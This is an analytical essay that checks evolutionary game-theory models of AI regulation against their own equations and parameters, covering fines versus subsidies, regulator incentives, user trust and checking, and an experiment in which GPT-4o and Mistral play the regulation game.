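It is unclear whether the nonlinear shape of the penalties is what makes compliance last. At full compliance, the linear penalties fall to zero but the nonlinear ones do not. With the paper's parameters, a firm would still face a penalty of 20 for cheating and an auditor one of 50. The two kinds of penalty therefore differ both in shape and in whether any penalty remains at full compliance, and the second difference alone gives firms and auditors a reason to keep complying.

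The paper's parameters also suggest a simpler cause for the instability. When firms and auditors all behave well, an actively supervising government pays 120 in subsidies and gains 100 in reputation, counting the loss it avoids, so it would do better to stop supervising actively. Under full supervision, a firm gains at least 162 by complying, whatever auditors do, so firms could not keep returning to violations unless supervision also weakened. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that supervision holds steady.

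*The Criteria of Chinese Regulatory Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a similar pattern. In its simulation, government regulation rises to a stable level, while third-party institutions and AI firms keep moving in and out of compliance. The paper concludes that spending ever more on government regulation is ineffective, and that government should concentrate on critical risks and handle the rest in cooperation with third parties.

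The payoffs don't support this finding. With the values used in the simulation, the government gains at least 3 by regulating, whatever the others do. Once it regulates, third parties gain at least 1 by doing the same, and firms then gain 3 by complying. All three shares should therefore rise to 1 and stay there. The paper's eigenvalues at (1,1,1) are −1, −3 and −3, all negative, which means that point is stable. The swings probably come from the firms' equation, which appears to lack the factor that stops growth when everyone complies. Without it, the share of complying firms can exceed 100 percent, and above 112.5 percent third parties would lose by regulating.

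### Paying regulators to keep watch

The alternative is to give regulators a reason to enforce when there is nobody to catch. In the third version of their model, Alalawi and colleagues let users see each regulator's reputation. Users who would otherwise adopt stay away if the regulator is lax, and the regulator then loses its funding. The equations for users and regulators become:

dy/dt = y(1 − y)b_U z[x + ε(1 − x)]

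dz/dt = z(1 − z)[−c_R + yb_R + y(1 − x)s]

At (1,1,1) the regulators' bracket is b_R − c_R, so the corner is stable if funding b_R exceeds the enforcement cost c_R and the fine u exceeds c_P. The reward for catching violators drops out of the condition because there are no violators at this corner. Regulators keep enforcing because they would otherwise risk losing users.

Alalawi and colleagues tested this in finite populations of 100 users, 100 firms and 100 regulators, with b_R = 4. At c_R = 0.5, conditional trust led to safe development and adoption at every reward level they tried for catching violators, whether unsafe AI was harmful or merely less useful. At c_R = 5, enforcement costs more than the funding it protects. When unsafe AI was harmful, trust, enforcement and safety never emerged. When it was still somewhat useful, conditional trust reduced adoption, because users waited for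 regulators who found enforcement too expensive. Large enough rewards then brought back the cycle. In the abstract of the journal version, published in January 2026, Alalawi and colleagues also say that the benefit depends on affordable regulation.

The system may not reach the good corner even if that corner is stable. If no regulators enforce, conditional users stay away, so they earn the same as people who never adopt and their number doesn't grow. In the replicator equations with c_R = 0.5, v = 0.5 and no reward for catching violators, enforcement cannot begin to recover from this state unless at least a seventh of users would adopt under an effective regulator.

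Fines that shrink as violations fall, the usual remedy for cycles, also work badly under conditional trust. No such remedy is needed there, because a fixed fine of 3 can already sustain full compliance. A fine of 3(1 − x), where x is the share of firms that comply, cannot sustain it, because the fine falls to zero as the last violators disappear. Compliance would stop at 5/6 even if every regulator enforced.

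*Both eyes open* compares two ways a government could pay private regulators to be vigilant. In its model, firms see how much a regulator has invested before deciding how safe to be. A bounty pays only for catching unsafe firms. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any regulator that missed a violation it should have caught.

In the model, good detection tools cost a regulator 1, and the payment is 1.2. If firms behave safely only when a well-equipped regulator is watching, a regulator that invests in the tools loses 1 under the bounty because it has no violations to catch, while one that doesn't invest breaks even. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator that invests earns 0.2 even though it catches nobody, and the one that doesn't invest earns nothing because it misses violations and forfeits its payment.

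The comparison is somewhat unfair to bounties. Good tools detect 60 percent of unsafe firms, so even if every firm is unsafe, a bounty of 1.2 brings in only 0.72 on average, which is less than the tools cost. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover the cost at first, but the income would still disappear once firms complied.

Vigilant payments can also undermine themselves. If firms become safe regardless of who regulates them, a regulator without good tools keeps the full 1.2, while one with good tools nets 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe firms can return. The scheme also requires a government that can discover what its regulators missed.

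### Who keeps checking?

Conditional trust relies on users who keep checking regulators' reputations. Alalawi and colleagues assume that users get this information without effort, and they leave out users who would trust any regulator. At (1,1,1), such users would do just as well as conditional users, and better if checking took any effort. Conditional users could then become rarer, which would weaken regulators' reason to enforce.

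*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a cost of checking. It defines trust as reduced monitoring and models repeated interactions between users and AI firms. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others check every round and stop using a product that proves unsafe. A fourth type checks every round until the firm has been safe several times in a row, then checks only occasionally. A fifth checks less often after repeated bad experiences. Firms choose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe firms pay a fixed penalty when users adopt.

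In an invented example, a firm earns 4 per round from adoption, safety costs 1 per round, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5 per round, and the relationship lasts ten rounds. Against users who always adopt, an unsafe firm averages 3.5 per round and a safe one 3. Against users who check every round, the unsafe firm loses its customer after the first round and averages 0.35, while the safe firm still earns 3. If all users adopt at first, the safe firm earns more when at least 16 percent of them check.

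When every firm is safe, checking only lowers a user's payoff, so users who never check do better. The share who check can then fall below 16 percent, at which point unsafe development becomes profitable again. Regulators who earn money only by catching violators face the same problem. Occasional checking makes it less severe. A user who checks the first three rounds and then a tenth of the rest makes 3.7 checks on average instead of ten. A penalty above 1 makes safety the better choice for firms even when nobody checks.

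Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that many people adopt, and safe AI that many people adopt. The third arises when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. A low checking cost also helps users leave the first outcome, since they can try a product and abandon it after one bad round. Simulations in which users and firms learn from their own experience instead of imitating others support the same conclusions. But the penalty is built into the model's rules, so no regulator has to decide whether imposing it is still worth the cost.

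## What do the models say about fines, subsidies and users, and can it be trusted?

Most of these papers end with advice to governments, and much of it is the same. The common advice is to fine firms that misbehave and give moderate rewards to those that comply. It also includes making compliance and enforcement cheaper, letting good conduct improve reputations, and teaching users to recognize and report bad content. The papers disagree on whether fines or subsidies work better, and on whether to punish users.

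Yao and colleagues find subsidies more effective than fines. Guo and colleagues find that, within a reasonable range, providers respond more to government rewards than to penalties. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripartite Stochastic Evolutionary Game and Simulation Research on User Privacy Protection*, recommend high fines with moderate rewards. Ma and Wang, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, find that heavier penalties help and that government rewards help only up to a threshold. They also recommend that governments reduce the excess profits from breaking the rules. Lei, Wu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Game Analysis of AI-Generated Disinformation Governance on UGC Platforms*, simulate platforms for user-generated content and find that a larger fine speeds up cooperation by all three parties, while a larger reward speeds up only the platforms' cooperation,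 and only slightly.

### Are subsidies more effective than fines?

Yao and colleagues' conclusion can be checked against their equation for firms. In the notation used here, a firm's gain from improving its privacy protection is

R_BH − R_BL − ΔC_B + zS + [p₁ − (1 − y)p₂](zF + L_B).

R_BH and R_BL are the firm's income with and without improved protection, and ΔC_B is the extra cost of improving it. S is the subsidy, F the fine and L_B the firm's own loss from a privacy breach. The probability of a breach is p₁ if the firm hasn't improved its protection and p₂ if it has. The risk for a firm that has improved disappears when users disclose their data, which is an odd assumption, since disclosure gives the firm more to leak.

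The subsidy enters at full value because it is certain, but the fine is multiplied by the difference in breach risk because it applies only after a breach. With the paper's values of p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.1, that difference lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so one unit of subsidy counts as much as 3.3 to 5 units of fine.

If regulation is strict and no user discloses data, the firm's gain from complying, at the paper's other values, is S + 0.2F − 1.8, where S is the subsidy and F is the fine. At the baseline fine of 0.5, firms comply once the subsidy exceeds 1.7. At the baseline subsidy of 0.5, they comply once the fine exceeds 6.5. In the simulations, firms refuse at a subsidy of 1 and comply at 2, which matches the formula. The finding that subsidies work better therefore follows from the assumption that firms are fined only if a breach occurs. If the model fined firms for neglecting protection whether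 or not a breach followed, a unit of fine would count as much as a unit of subsidy.

Yao and colleagues also tested the two instruments in different settings. They varied the fine where strict regulation earns the government a reputation worth 1, and the subsidy where it earns 4. In the first setting the government starts out preferring lax regulation, so a fine has to change the government's behavior as well as the firm's. The comparison also leaves out who pays. A subsidy of 1.7 costs the government 1.7 for every complying firm. With a fine of 6.5, the government pays each complying firm 0.5 and collects an average of 0.65 from it, because even complying firms occasionally breach the rules.

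Other authors wrote their payoffs differently and so built in a different rate of exchange between the two instruments.

| Study | Fine that matches a subsidy of 1 under strict enforcement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 3.3 to 5 | The fine follows only a breach |
| Wang and colleagues | At least 2.5 at the start | The fine follows only a leak |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Both are certain |
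| Lei and colleagues | About 0.4 | Losses weigh more than gains |

The last row comes from prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Lei and colleagues use the pair's 1992 estimates for individuals, in which a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. With these estimates, a fine of 4 counts as 7.6 and a reward of 4 counts as 3.4. The cost of governing content stays at 5 because they weight only uncertain gains and losses. But in their payoff table, a passive platform under strict supervision always pays the fine, so the fine is as certain as the cost.

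Neither fines nor rewards decide the outcome in this model. The authors chose the baseline values partly to make full cooperation stable, and every fine and reward they tried led to full cooperation. Under their equations, it would stay stable even without fines or rewards for platforms, because reputational damage and compensation owed to users are enough to keep platforms cooperating. Their results on fines and rewards therefore show only how these affect the speed of convergence.

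### Why should subsidies be moderate?

The warning against large subsidies has a better basis, although it too depends on how the model counts payoffs. In Yao and colleagues' payoff table, a government facing compliant firms and cautious users gains 2.65 − S from strict regulation, where S is the subsidy. If the subsidy exceeds 2.65, the government turns lax and stops paying it, and firms stop complying. The simulations show such fluctuations at subsidies above 3. (The paper's equation for the government differs slightly from its table and gives a limit of 3.1.) Under the payoff table, raising the subsidy from 4 to 5 would lower average compliance from 59 to 45 percent.

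Wang and colleagues tried rewards of 0, 5, 10 and 20, and only 10 led to the outcome they wanted. At 20, which they call too high, compliance by firms first rose and then fell as the government withdrew from enforcement. This is because, when all firms comply and all users disclose, the government gains 20 minus the reward by enforcing, which is zero at a reward of 20.

In Lei and colleagues' model, the government pays the reward whether or not it supervises strictly, so the reward cancels out of its decision and there is no size above which it weakens enforcement. They still suggest that larger rewards might weaken enforcement, which is plausible, but their equations don't include such an effect.

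The practical question is whether the regulator pays the subsidy and would save money by relaxing its oversight. Yao and colleagues base their subsidy partly on the lower income tax rate that Chinese law grants to certain high-tech firms. An internet regulator doesn't fund that tax break from its budget, and the tax break wouldn't end if the regulator stopped inspecting.

### Should governments punish users?

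Guo and colleagues find that governance works better when government penalties fall mainly on users, and that users respond more to penalties from providers than to penalties from the government. Wang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, with light penalties for users, generous compensation and cheap complaint procedures. The two papers give users different roles. In Guo and colleagues' model, users are expected to help govern disinformation, and they face penalties if they don't. In Wang and colleagues' model, users risk having their data leaked, and the government fines them only for false complaints.

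In Wang and colleagues' payoff table, a user whose data has not leaked pays the fine for false complaints with probability 0.8, the same probability with which a user whose data has leaked seeks compensation. With the baseline fine of 10 and a leak probability of 0.3, the average user pays 5.6 in fines for false complaints, more than half the value of using the service. At a fine of 15, users initially lose by disclosing data even if every firm protects it and every regulator enforces. The advice to fine users lightly therefore depends on the assumption that most users whose data has not leaked complain anyway.

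Lei and colleagues put more weight on digital literacy, which they define as a low probability of using AI maliciously and a high willingness to monitor others. In their model, a government loses credibility when users catch it being lenient. With the paper's values, this loss outweighs the cost of strict supervision once willingness to monitor exceeds about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This matches the simulations, where the government supervises leniently at 0.1 and strictly at 0.5 and 0.9. Platforms govern actively and users take part in all three cases, so literacy changes only the government's behavior in this experiment.

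In the simulation, all three parties cooperate faster when users are more inclined to misuse AI, because this inclination multiplies the penalties that users expect if they don't take part. The paper interprets this as a sign that moderate risk can stimulate cooperation. It still advises governments to reduce malicious use, which is sensible, but the simulation doesn't support that advice.

### Do good intentions at the start matter?

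Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report that the parties' initial willingness affects the outcome. Wang and colleagues set each party's initial willingness at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Only four of the 27 combinations led to, or close to, the state in which firms protect data, users disclose it and the government enforces. All four started with users at 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of them disclosed data. In three of the four, the government also started at 0.8, and the firms' starting level didn't matter. In the fourth, the government started at 0.5 and firms at 0.8.

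This bistability comes from the payoffs. With the baseline reward of 10, the government gains 30y − 10 − 10x by enforcing, where y is the share of users who disclose their data and x is the share of firms that comply. If all firms comply, the government gains from enforcing only while more than two-thirds of users disclose. Users initially gain from disclosing only if firms protect the data and the government enforces. Once users stop disclosing, the government has little reason to enforce to bring them back.

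Wang and colleagues also add random shocks to each equation, in proportion to x(1 − x) for firms and the equivalent terms for users and the government, so the shocks vanish when everyone in a population makes the same choice. Larger shocks make the paths more erratic, and firms are the most sensitive to them. As written, the same random term enters all three equations, so a shock that makes firms more careful also makes users more trusting and the government stricter. A real data leak would probably frighten users away while making the government stricter.

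Each reported path is the average of ten runs, which can be misleading when two outcomes are stable. An average compliance rate of 60 percent could mean that about 60 percent of firms complied in every run, or that all firms complied in six runs and none in the other four.

### Where do the numbers come from?

Yao and colleagues explain their sources in more detail than many authors do, which makes the weak points easy to find. They set p₁, the probability of a breach at a firm with poor protection, at 0.3 on the basis of a 2018 survey by the China Consumers Association. The survey attributed 34.4 percent of leaks to criminals using malware and phishing sites, and 26.2 percent to operators collecting unnecessary data. These percentages measure how common each cause is among leaks, not how often a firm has a leak. They base the value of 0.1 for p₂ on a report that most companies now consider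 privacy when designing applications, which implies a lower risk but doesn't support a specific number.

The subsidy and the breach loss have similar problems. The subsidy is set at 10 percent of the firm's costs, based on local research grants and a cut in income tax from 25 to 15 percent, although income tax is charged on profit. The breach loss is set at 20 percent of costs, based on IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost 4.88 million dollars in 2024, without a figure for the firm's costs.

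The paper's main conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities. A unit of subsidy would be worth 20 to 25 units of fine if they were 0.05 and 0.01, but only slightly more than one if they were 0.9 and 0.1. Yao and colleagues also adjusted other values to produce each of the seven equilibria they wanted to display, so the simulations cannot show which is likely.

Wang and colleagues chose their parameter values using earlier studies, industry reports and their own assumptions, then asked experts to review them. They varied 28 parameters by up to 10 percent and found that firms and users react most to the cost of protecting data. They conclude that lowering this cost should come first. But the cost is set at 20 and enters the firm's equation at full weight, while the reputational gain and the reward are each set at 10, so a 10 percent change in the cost is a bigger change.

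Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack real data and say they aim to study how choices evolve over time. They consulted people in the industry and officials in Wuhan and Hubei about values that are hard to measure. Wang and colleagues call for surveys and industry data to check their simulations, and concede that they haven't considered how well rewards and penalties work in practice. It is reasonable to build a model before the data exist, and such a model can show that a subsidy may undermine the regulator who pays it. The models give weaker support for ranking subsidies above fines, because the size of the difference depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.

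### Can a government be a population?

If z is the probability that a single national government regulates strictly, that government has no other regulators to imitate. It would have to regulate strictly at some times and laxly at others, compare the results and shift toward whichever approach gave it the higher payoff. A user can experiment with a chatbot this way every day, but a government makes major AI rules every few years, and it can announce them before firms choose.

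The payoffs in Yao and colleagues' model don't suit the provincial data bureaus it includes in the government, though these bureaus might well copy one another. The model credits strict regulation with the whole gain in the government's reputation, but a single bureau would share that gain with the others while bearing its own enforcement costs. It would therefore be tempted to leave enforcement to them, and the model leaves out this temptation.

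Even for ordinary people, imitation is a doubtful assumption. In *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) point to experiments in which people changed strategies quite differently from how the models assume, and cooperation didn't spread as predicted. They also complain that many papers on cooperation open by promising an immediate impact on human societies. They are criticizing evolutionary game theory in general. The objections here to the AI regulation models are based on the equations and parameter tables in the papers presenting those models, not on a published critique of such models.

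The objection weakens some results more than others. A stable corner is a strict Nash equilibrium, so a single calculating government would also have no reason to deviate from it on its own. Results about speed, cycles and starting points depend much more on imitation. In Wang and colleagues' model, the government stops enforcing when few users disclose data, because enforcing has a lower immediate payoff than not enforcing. A government that looked ahead could enforce at a loss until users returned, and initial willingness would then matter much less.

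### What do two strategies leave out?

Yao and colleagues list as a limitation that their model only lets governments choose between strict and lax regulation, and mention that the European Union's AI Act varies its requirements with the level of risk. Lei and colleagues defend giving each party only two strategies by pointing to separate parameters for how intensively a platform reviews content or a government supervises. But they fix these parameters in advance, so no party can adjust them.

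Traulsen and Glynatsi point out more generally that a model cannot explain the presence or absence of behavior it leaves out. For example, firms in these models cannot pretend to comply. Suppose, in an invented extension of Yao and colleagues' model, that regulation is strict, users don't disclose data, and a firm can spend 0.5 on measures that look good enough to earn the subsidy but don't reduce breaches.

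| Policy | Gain from real protection | Gain from cosmetic protection |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy 2, fine 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Subsidy 0.5, fine 7 | 0.1 | 0 |

Adding this one strategy reverses the paper's advice, because firms can now get the subsidy by only appearing to prevent breaches, while the fine still favors firms that actually prevent them. Governments could audit the firms they subsidize, but audits cost money and the model doesn't include them.

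The models also leave out some harms that regulation can cause. Lei and colleagues say their model omits suppressed innovation and the chilling effect of strict moderation on free expression. Their "desirable" state is therefore desirable by definition, and the model cannot show whether lenient supervision would serve the public better.

### Is there any evidence from outside the models?

Lei and colleagues present what they call a practical validation using Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They changed nine parameters to suit the platform, including lowering the governance cost from 5 to 4, raising the fine from 4 to 5, and raising users' willingness to monitor from 0.5 to 0.8. The simulation again reached full cooperation, this time faster. Lower costs and heavier penalties would produce that result in these equations whatever happened on Douyin. They didn't compare the simulation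 with any observed outcome, such as how much false content the platform removed or how many users reported it.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* replaces the replicator equation with language models that choose for the players. Their instructions include the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' game. All three players ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and on Mistral Large in others. Each game lasted either one round or ten, the players did not communicate, and enforcement again cost either 0.5 or 5.

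The clearest test concerns conditional trust. Alalawi and colleagues' theory predicts that it works when enforcement is cheap but fails when enforcement is expensive and unsafe AI is harmful. In single-round games, GPT-4o's players tended to trust and comply whether enforcement was cheap or expensive, while Mistral's tended toward distrust, unsafe development and lax regulation in both cases. GPT-4o's results therefore matched the theory only when enforcement was cheap, and Mistral's only when it was expensive.

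Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. Among Mistral's players, cooperation and trust fell at first and then recovered. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* hypothesizes that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes picked up from their training data. Because GPT-4o and Mistral behaved differently, it is hard to use either as a stand-in for real firms, users or regulators. The games also don't test the replicator equation, because the three players each see only their own game and have no population to imitate.
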